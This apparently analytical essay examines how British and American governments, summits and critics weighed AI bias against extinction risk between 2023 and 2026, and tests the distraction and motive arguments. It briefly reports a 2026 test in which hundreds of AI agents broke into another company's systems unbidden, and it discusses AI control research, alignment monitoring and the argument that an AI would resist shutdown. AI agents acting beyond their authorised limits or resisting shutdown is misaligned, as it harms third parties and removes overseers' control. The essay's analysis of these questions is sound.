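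A host chooses its summit's title partly to suit its own interests. India wanted investment and access to technology, and NewsX (2026) reports that its IT minister announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. The summits show which subjects governments could present together in public, but what a government told its own staff to study is better evidence of which risks it dropped.

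### The British institute and bias

On the second day of the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak launched an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems. Its original remit, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, was to explore every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely. The institute did some work on social harms. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute warns of LLM dangers* reported that it had repeated earlier experiments on image generators and found, as others had, that they tended to produce pictures with racial stereotypes.

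The Labour party, which replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, had promised in its manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models and to ban creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change.

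Kyle defended both claims ten days later. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance (checking that systems do what their makers claim) and a competition to fund ways of reducing discrimination. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name fitted the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 announcement, which listed bias first among the risks. It may still be a fair description of what most of the staff did, because a government can announce a wider range of work than a new organisation has time to do.

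Critics objected to the change of remit for different reasons. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned", The Independent reported in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing and accused the department of downgrading its standards, according to UKTN (2025). The AI Now Institute (2025), a research group that Kate Crawford co-founded, objected instead to the government institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory, arguing that frontier models have security weaknesses that make them dangerous in military use. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, presented the change as a retreat from safety in general.

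Meyer's headline is misleading about catastrophe. In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited an international report led by Yoshua Bengio and said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the government had to take that possibility seriously and that the institute would be critical to dealing with it. Loss of control therefore stayed in the institute's remit under a new name.

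The institute still covered some present harms as well as existential ones. Kyle gave it a new team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse of AI, such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Criminals were already using AI for both. The government kept present harms that involve a criminal and dropped those that can arise when a lawful organisation uses software as intended, such as biased decisions about loans.

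This case gives the distraction hypothesis some support, because Kyle justified leaving bias out by saying that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks. But he counted fraud among those risks, and extinction was a small part of his argument. American politics may also have influenced the decision. Freedom of speech was not on the 2023 list of risks for the institute to study, so it is odd that officials announced that the institute would not focus on it. The announcement would, however, have reassured an American administration that had just complained in Paris about censorship. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, and Kyle gave a different reason, that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

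### Fairness and safety in Washington

There is much better evidence of the motive in the United States. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both families of risk. It made developers of the most powerful systems report their safety tests to the government and told federal agencies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. In their platform of July 2024, the Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Donald Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. In a replacement order three days later, he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". George Mason University (2025) connects this wording with the belief that Biden's order had encouraged social engineering.

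The administration dropped terms that both communities used. Wired reported in March 2025 that new instructions for scientists working with the US AI Safety Institute left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and asked them to reduce ideological bias instead. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In his statement, he complained that officials had for too long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

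The word "demonstrable" sets a standard of evidence. A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice attack a computer network, but demonstrating that a future system would escape human control is much harder. Applied strictly, the standard would exclude the most speculative versions of existential risk but not bias, which *Gender Shades* had measured seven years earlier. Lack of evidence therefore cannot explain why Lutnick left bias off his list. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, nonetheless saw the renaming mainly as continuity. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie argued that the institute's core mission had survived, and that this reflected support from both parties.

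The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, went into more detail. It recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, which suggests that the recommendation was at least partly a political signal.

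The recommendation was also narrower than a ban on studying unfairness, since "bias" is not among the three subjects to be deleted and the framework lists managing harmful bias among the features of trustworthy AI. But the plan also used the word in another sense, saying that federal agencies should buy language models only from developers whose systems were "free from top-down ideological bias". Fortune (2025) traced this to a complaint by Trump's loudest supporters in the technology industry that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had a liberal slant. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". One of its examples was a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures of them.

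Trump thus kept bias as a legitimate public concern but changed who suffered from it and what caused it. Buolamwini and Gebru had worried that companies did too little to make their products work for darker-skinned women, whereas the White House worried that companies had adjusted their products to favour diversity over accuracy. In another order, signed in December 2025, Trump objected that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. This objection challenges the concern itself, because some people who worry about algorithmic discrimination do want a company to change a program that is accurate on average but makes worse mistakes about one group.

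The plan took up several other risks. Trump's officials proposed a research centre on AI's effects on jobs, retraining for workers who lose them, and measures to stop fake recordings from corrupting court evidence. They also wanted the government to test frontier models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and to fund research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on AI control, which includes methods to stop a system from doing damage even if it is trying to. People in AI safety had campaigned for such research for years. The officials justified it by the armed forces' need for systems that behave predictably, and did not mention extinction as a reason.

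Worry about extinction therefore probably did not push fairness out of American policy. If it had, the politicians who removed fairness should have been among those most worried about extinction. But Vance had mocked hand-wringing about safety five months before the plan appeared, and Trump had revoked the safety tests in Biden's order along with its rules on discrimination. The administration explained its decisions by citing free speech, competition with China and opposition to diversity programmes. A weaker version of the distraction hypothesis is still possible, in which years of warnings about catastrophe left fairness with fewer defenders when Trump attacked it, but nothing in these documents shows that this happened.

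### Catastrophe returns to politics

By early 2025 concern about extinction seemed to be losing its place in politics as well, but it began to recover that autumn with support from people who rarely agree. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Hinton and Bengio; Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had led the American armed forces; and Prince Harry.

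The 2025 statement drew signatories from a wider political range than the 2023 letters and asked for much more than a six-month pause. Its preamble listed unemployment, lost freedoms and threats to national security as well as extinction, so signatories did not need to share the same fear. Bannon could sign to defend workers, and Hinton because he feared that machines would take over. A month earlier, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill that would require companies to submit their most advanced systems for federal evaluation of risks, including the risk that people would lose control of them.

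In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The incident gave politicians and executives a real case to argue about of AI systems acting together outside the limits their makers had set, which sceptics had until then been able to describe as science fiction. It killed nobody and does not show that AI can cause extinction.

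More than 1,300 employees of the leading AI laboratories then signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the industry to slow its progress, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before he had full rights to his shares.

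On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate the pace of development and that governments cooperate internationally. ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Executives were now discussing limits on AI development, their companies' main activity, whereas the sentence they had signed in 2023 required nothing of them. Critics suspected that the warnings also served as marketing. On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, and the Associated Press reported that they told its members that AI could endanger everyone.

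The concern that drew laughter in the White House briefing room in March 2023 had gained much more standing by the time it was raised before the Security Council, whose members deal with war and nuclear weapons. Inviting someone to speak there means treating the danger as one that governments ought to discuss, but it does not show that they accept the remedy.

### Trump's refusal and his accord

Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. At his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he told reporters that whoever won with AI would win (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). In his view, all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also attributed the campaign against AI to a conspiracy (CNA, *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings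 mount*, 2026), which dismisses the concern without answering it. He said he refused to slow down because the country needed to stay ahead of China. Someone could agree with him and still think the danger is real, since a person who fears superintelligence might fear a Chinese one more.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, expected little from other politicians either. Garekar saw a divided, inactive Congress and a Chinese government pursuing its own rules, and thought significant laws or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. Part of this forecast needed revision ten days later, when Trump met Xi Jinping and the American government then announced a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the subject.

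On 29 September Trump also signed an accord at the White House with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) described it as voluntary and listed its main elements as internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called it morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

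Within about two weeks, Trump refused a slowdown and then signed up to a much milder accord of voluntary promises. He did so while dismissing the argument that had made the accord seem necessary.

The follow-up makes the contrast sharper. On 3 December officials met the six companies to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported from a White House statement:

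- By 31 December 2026, each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models and announce a process for internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for those controls in place and aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor the "alignment" of models (whether they pursue the goals their makers intend) and to stop them getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". They reflect a concern about loss of control, limited to the kind of misbehaviour seen in July. A day after the meeting, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, still said that many experts feared AI might escape control and destroy humanity, but that Trump did not share their fears. None of the deadlines CNA listed deals with discrimination or jobs.

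Trump meanwhile changed the vocabulary again. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", to be led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep America ahead of the world (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The tabloid RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that he had ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that a White House spokeswoman said the name reflected the technology's promise. Bostrom had made superintelligence famous as a danger, and the signatories of October 2025 had asked governments to ban it. A year later, the term was the American government's preferred name for the whole field.

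### Different ranges at the same moment

National governments accepted different concerns at the same time because they faced different problems. The Indian government needed foreign investment and feared that a few American and Chinese companies would keep most of the benefits of AI, so unequal access was a natural subject for its summit. The British government had the AI Security Institute, which employed many specialists in severe risks, and could keep loss of control on its agenda without much public argument. By 2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, and its mission was to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI. The American government saw AI mainly as a contest with China, so any call to slow down looked like a proposal to let China win. A government that sees AI this way more easily accepts concerns about risks an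 enemy might exploit, such as cyberattacks, than about risks that come from moving too fast.

Party affiliation only partly explains politicians' positions on AI risks. American politicians split largely along party lines over fairness, with Democrats writing it into federal policy and Republicans taking it out. But Republicans disagreed with each other about extinction risk. Bannon wanted a ban on superintelligence, Hawley wanted compulsory tests, and Trump wanted to win the race to develop AI.

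In November 2026, the conservative columnist in Townhall praised Trump's accord and opposed a complete halt because of China. But the columnist also wanted companies to stop racing to build AI that improves itself, and to use at least 75% of their computing power to serve people, above all by curing disease. The columnist cited one poll from September in which most people, including Trump voters, favoured immediately halting the development of superintelligence, and another in which 63% believed that it could destroy humanity. Answers to such questions depend a good deal on wording, and people may favour a halt without caring enough to change their vote. But if the polls are even roughly right, Trump was calling something that worried many of his own voters a conspiracy.

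The column also criticised "nudify" apps, which make fake naked pictures of real people, in the same sentence as autonomous hacking and forecasts of catastrophe. Its writer seems to have felt no need to choose between present harms and larger ones. Other present harms gained political force outside Washington. In November, Trump said he was "100 percent in favor" of superintelligence while urging states to welcome data centres. People were increasingly asking how much electricity and water these centres used. Such complaints don't depend on any theory about intelligent machines, and a governor can respond to them by refusing planning permission.

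Officials and journalists also differed on which concerns were legitimate. When Trump scoffed at the warnings in September 2026, CBS News reported that he had dismissed regulation "despite warnings from tech leaders", and CNA's headline included the phrase "as warnings mount". In Hallin's terms, Trump put the concern in the sphere of deviance, while these reporters treated it as at least legitimate controversy. Berliner Zeitung's November opinion piece *Die Welt muss Trump stoppen, eine Superintelligenz zu bauen* (2026) went further and argued that the world must stop Trump from building a superintelligence. It quoted his claim to the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

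Reporters can take Amodei's argument seriously without having to act on it, and a dispute between a president and the heads of the largest AI companies is news whoever is right. But if Trump admitted that extinction was a reasonable fear, people would ask why he was encouraging the AI race. He could accept audits and deadlines more easily, because he could present them as ordinary good management by companies he wanted to win.

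## Do the arguments for shutting out a concern hold?

Trump called the warnings about AI a conspiracy but gave no argument that people who fear extinction could answer. Other critics argue that the warnings distract from present harms and that the people who issue them stand to gain. People who fear extinction also dismiss present harms and sceptics, sometimes with no better reasoning than Trump's.

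Crawford and Calo made the distraction argument in 2016, and *Nature*'s editors and several prominent critics took it up in 2023. After Hinton said his critics' concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, replied in *Fast Company* that she was stunned anyone could say this of harms already falling on black people, women and insecure workers. In August, Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna urged readers of *Scientific American* to focus on real harm instead of hype about the end of humanity. Joy Buolamwini argued in her book *Unmasking AI* that ranking hypothetical extinction above existing harm draws money and lawmakers' attention away from people already suffering.

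### The distraction argument in four premises

None of these critics set the argument out step by step, but together they suggest four premises:

1. Attention, money and political time for AI risks are limited.
2. Existential risk takes some of them.
3. Present harms would otherwise have received what existential risk takes.
4. Present harms matter more.

If all four are true, people should give less attention and money to extinction, but they would still have no reason to treat it as unworthy of discussion. A hospital may spend more on heart disease than on a rare brain tumour because heart disease kills more of its patients, but its doctors still regard the tumour as a real danger.

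Attention and money are limited in any one place. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. But AI risks compete with every other subject, not just with each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, point out that only about half a percent of people in Gallup polls name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue, although many say they are worried about AI when asked about it. A campaigner against biased hiring software could therefore gain far more attention by drawing it from inflation or immigration than from the risk of extinction.

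Work on existential risk does take time and money, but some of it also helps with present harms. A law that makes companies report serious failures can reveal a discriminatory program as well as one that evades its makers' controls. In other cases the two concerns conflict. Swoboda and colleagues, who reconstructed the distraction argument in order to test it, give the example of removing biased and abusive text from the data a model learns from. Someone worried about bias might put this first, while some accounts of existential risk imply that it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a laboratory with one small team would have to choose which concern to work on.

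The argument depends most on the claim that present harms would otherwise have received the money and attention, which is also the hardest part to establish. A donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for an audit of hiring software, or bought mosquito nets. The psychologist Steven Pinker mocked parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money, for moving from preventing malaria to imagining a galaxy full of supercomputers. His statement appeared on the economics blog Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). If he is right about where the movement's effort came from, the people who lost out were malaria patients rather than people whom software had treated unfairly.

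Swoboda and colleagues looked for four ways in which critics say talk of extinction distracts from other concerns: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. They found these claims largely unsupported. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

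Their examples show that politicians can attend to both kinds of risk at once, but the same politicians might have done more about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also suggest that attention to one worry about AI may increase attention to others. Extinction is such a large outcome that anyone who takes it seriously has to consider many routes to it, including cyberattacks and weak oversight of companies. Narayanan once made the distraction argument himself but has since said publicly that he was wrong. He distinguished a claim about what individuals worry about, which experiments can test, from a claim about which coalitions influence policy. On the second claim, he thought the two communities had often benefited from each other's campaigns since Biden's 2023 order, even though they were generally unwilling to work together.

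Concerns that complement each other can still hurt each other in a political fight. If a campaigner lists five dangers, an opponent can answer the weakest and ignore the other four.

The distraction argument is more plausible for cybersecurity than for bias. Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who had worried about extinction himself in 2016, wrote that "this focus on AI causing human extinction is going to get people killed", as quoted by the podcaster Liron Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. In cybersecurity, the same specialists have to deal with both extinction risk and present-day attacks. If managers tell a security team to prepare for a superintelligence that no defence could stop, the team may fix fewer of the vulnerabilities that today's programs exploit. But much of the work serves both purposes. A team that keeps AI agents inside a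 test environment protects against ordinary break-ins and also learns something about controlling stronger systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a related complaint about the press, estimating that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic got orders of magnitude more attention than that summer's hacks by AI agents. They give no count of articles. They explain the difference by saying that hacks are in the news every day and that these had done no known harm to ordinary people. If that is the reason, the hacks would have received little coverage even if Coxon had kept his job, which suggests that his resignation did not distract the press from them.

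### How unlikely must a disaster be?

The last premise, that present harms matter more, could mean that they are more certain, more unjust or easier to prevent. They are more certain: a court that relied on a wrong risk score has already harmed somebody, while nobody has died in an AI takeover. But certainty is only one factor in how much a risk matters. The philosopher Huw Price argued in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that critics of extinction warnings had neglected a basic rule of risk management, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

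One of Price's examples is the American space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed seven people. Engineers had warned the evening before that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for a disaster risk of one in 100,000, but the agency's engineers estimated it at about one in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the stricter standard of commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights.

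With eight billion people alive, a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives, and a 1% chance to 80 million. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, which would mean an expected loss of more than 800 million lives. These figures leave out future generations, whom some philosophers would count. To dismiss the concern, a critic must be almost certain that the estimates are wrong. Price thought that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be that certain, and he called their dismissal "little short of reckless".

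Price considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, which holds that if a tiny probability matters whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone can demand anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. His argument therefore depends on those claims, which many writers distrust. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and the laboratories' percentages guesswork. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most of the worried insiders know very little about the fields from which they expect catastrophe to come, such as the spread of epidemics.

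These are good reasons to distrust any particular figure, but they don't justify dismissing the risk, because someone who thinks that nobody can estimate its probability can't claim to know that it is below one in ten million.

Price's rule is best read as a rule about which concerns deserve a hearing, not how much money they should get. It can also count against the warnings, if they make disaster more likely. *Nature*'s editors feared that stories of an all-powerful machine would encourage countries to race to build it. Something similar has happened with companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, which then set off much of the competition that Bostrom's readers now want to slow down. People who fear extinction should find this objection harder to dismiss than the charge of distraction,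 because it appeals to that same fear.

### Who gains from a warning?

In its commercial form, the motive argument is that a company saying its product might end the world is advertising how powerful the product is. In its political form, the argument is that large companies frighten governments into passing rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a fiercely partisan article, accused Dario Amodei of "gunning for the creation of an AI cartel" with his essay of September 2026, and treated Sam Altman as his partner. Talking Points Memo observed suspicion among mostly left-leaning critics of AI too, who had reacted to Coxon's warning by saying, almost reflexively, that the industry was just trying to scare them.

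The accusers disagree about what the warnings are supposed to achieve. *Nature*'s editors thought that warnings about an all-powerful machine helped companies by weakening the case for regulation. The Dossier argued that companies were using the same warnings to get regulation. A company might seek each result at different times, but a single warning can hardly achieve both.

Companies' lobbying partly tests the claim that the largest of them have used fear of extinction to win regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom later vetoed. It would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few small companies would have had to comply. Developers of those models would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and they would have faced legal action if they failed to take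 reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. If the claim were right, the largest companies should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI opposed it and said that such rules should come from Washington, and Google and Meta also objected. Anthropic asked for changes, obtained many of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Newsom said in his veto that the bill could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

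Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed certain federal or European arrangements. Anthropic plausibly had a selfish motive, since it already published the kind of safety policy the law requires, so the law required little new work from it and made its competitors do the same. But the heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas a cartel trying to keep out newcomers would want them to fall on smaller companies.

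Political spending also shows that the AI industry doesn't have a single motive, and much of its money has gone towards preventing regulation. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million that opposes candidates who favour strict state laws on AI. In the autumn of 2026, Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a *New York Times* story that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Anthropic had meanwhile given $20 million to a group on the other side.

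Companies with dangerous products have usually played down the risks, and Swoboda and colleagues give tobacco and energy executives as examples. They also cite a complaint that whistleblowers filed with the American financial regulator in 2024, alleging that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling the authorities about safety problems. If the allegation is true, it suggests that OpenAI did not expect to profit from public alarm, since those employees could have added to it.

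A weaker charge survives, which is that a company can gain a reputation for responsibility, and an invitation to advise governments, by warning in general terms while it resists particular laws. Altman signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, which cost OpenAI nothing, and the following year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a bill that might have cost it a good deal. Nothing in the record rules out the charge against OpenAI. It fits Anthropic less well, although Anthropic supported regulation more readily once legislators had softened the text.

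By the autumn of 2026 the warnings were hurting AI companies' business. The newsletter Big Technology pointed out that politicians had seized on them to demand hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. It concluded that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". The journalist Jesse Singal noted in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI had also announced it would withhold its latest model because of safety concerns. A company that withholds a finished product gives up revenue and lets its rivals catch up. OpenAI's net loss is hard to estimate, however, because its agents had already broken into other organisations' systems, and another such incident after a release might have brought lawsuits or a government ban.

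Self-interested motives are easy to find on every side. Big Technology mentions the book deals, podcast appearances and lobbying jobs open to people who denounce their former employers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, tells people not to panic, but Singal thinks it silly to treat him as impartial, because his company sells AI chips and few people would lose more from a slowdown.

None of this settles whether AI could cause extinction. If a fire alarm salesman tells a school that its wiring is dangerous, the head teacher should give his word little weight but still have an electrician check the wiring. A speaker's motive matters most when a claim rests on their word alone, as did Coxon's statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone within a few years. It matters much less when outsiders can examine the evidence, or when the claim is an argument. For example,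 the argument that a system with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off is equally good or bad whether Huang or Hinton makes it.

### Sincere but wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that warnings about AI may be "sincere but simply wrong", and harmful to safety as well. Most of the public debate in September 2026 assumed instead that the people giving the warnings were either right or lying. Narayanan and Kapoor thought both sides took it for granted that these people were geniuses and argued only about whether they were good or evil.

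Their own position is that AI is a normal technology, meaning that it will matter about as much as the industrial revolution did but that people can manage it with familiar methods. They expect society to adopt advanced AI slowly, doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, and think people can control AI systems without first ensuring that the systems share human goals. They mainly recommend building resilience, which is society's ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. According to a summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology* by the blogger oliviahelens, who disagrees with them, they also think that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

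Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophe. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since the 2009 swine flu pandemic, most of which governments never carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor say preparation is worse in cybersecurity, because its specialists have no tradition of studying catastrophic failures. They think AI amplifies such dangers, and want governments to strengthen defences against the dangers themselves instead of relying on safer models.

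The computer scientist Cal Newport holds a related view in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he blames the eccentric aims of a few companies rather than AI progress in general. Prospect's article suggests that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself. Both views are compatible with Coxon being sincere.

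In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress towards superintelligence, disputes almost all of this, including the claim that one can separate out a category of "speculative risk" and give it low priority. The disagreement matters for deciding what counts as a legitimate concern, because calling a risk "speculative" can exclude it before anyone has looked at the reasons to worry about it. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is reasonable when it separates risks with a well-understood cause, such as a virus that spreads through the air, from those that depend on an invention nobody has made.

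But a risk can cross that line. Amodei has said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Narayanan and Kapoor found his wording somewhat exaggerated but thought the possibility deserved study. They complained that security experts didn't find it worth thinking about. Under a strict rule against speculation, those experts would have had no reason to start thinking about it.

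### Too small, too woke, in denial

People who fear extinction sometimes dismiss present harms, such as biased loan decisions, as distractions because extinction would be worse. This reasoning considers the size of a harm but ignores its probability and how much anyone can do about it. It would also exclude nearly everything governments deal with, including heart disease and most wars. A more careful version of the argument is that a superintelligence that shared human values would not discriminate, so solving the larger problem would also solve bias, whereas fixing bias in today's software would not solve the larger problem. Even if that is true, it does not help someone who needs a loan this year. It also assumes that the larger problem will be solved and that people will agree on whose values the machine should share.

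Opponents of fairness work often call it "woke", which attributes a political identity to the researcher without addressing the measurement. ProPublica's counts of the mistakes made by COMPAS, for example, are the same whether the reader is conservative or progressive. People can still reasonably have political disagreements about which kind of equality a risk score should provide. Calling the work "woke" without explaining such a preference is an attempt to avoid that debate.

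The complaint about left-wing bias in chatbots should be treated the same way. Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, and Swoboda and colleagues note that Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Gemini's critics had presented evidence, as Buolamwini and Gebru had for other programs.

Some writers who fear extinction make the distraction argument in reverse. They say that campaigns about bias discredited the word "safety" among Trump's officials, who then stopped listening to warnings about catastrophe as well. To meet the same test as their opponents, these writers need to show that the officials would otherwise have listened. That is doubtful, because Trump's stated reason for refusing a slowdown was competition with China.

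Shapira calls sceptics of AI extinction risk "doom denialists". The word "denialist" normally refers to people who reject overwhelming evidence, such as the evidence that the climate is warming. There is no comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction. Experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely that, as Swoboda and colleagues observe, at least one group must be fundamentally wrong, and nobody yet knows which.

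"Denial" is a fairer charge when the dispute is about what existing systems can do, since anyone can test them. Singal used the term this way in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, where he accused some left-wing critics, including Bender and Hanna, of letting moral outrage affect their judgement of how useful AI is. One reader answered that whether these systems really think still matters, because it affects which jobs they can take over. It would be odd to call that answer denial, since it responds to the substance of Singal's argument.

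Abuse also goes the other way. In *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers “F—king Stupid”*, Shapira says that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins attributed to him a sentence he never wrote, refused an invitation to debate and called superintelligence an "imaginary god machine", though this is only one party's version of events. Hutchins has also argued in a video that doomers are distorting priorities in cybersecurity. People could check that claim, but the insults made it less likely that anyone would.

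Other critics point to the unusual habits of people in AI safety. Many of these people come from effective altruism or the rationalist movement, which tries to help people reason with less bias. Singal, who says he donates to effective altruist causes, grants that these circles have plenty of oddities, including unconventional love lives, but replies that this has no bearing on whether their claims are true. He criticises Newport for a *New York Times* column that attributed AI leaders' apocalyptic talk to the way rationalists always think. Newport's observation does have some force, because if an executive believed in catastrophe before joining the industry, the executive's worry is poor evidence of an alarming discovery inside the laboratory. But the observation doesn't affect evidence that outsiders can see.

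In a May 2026 essay listed by Shapira, the writer Robert Wright accused the pro-AI lobby of using another label, smearing Senator Bernie Sanders, Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. This label carries a threat as well as contempt, because it suggests that answering these people is dangerous, whereas a critic who calls them foolish may still have to answer them.

### Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker

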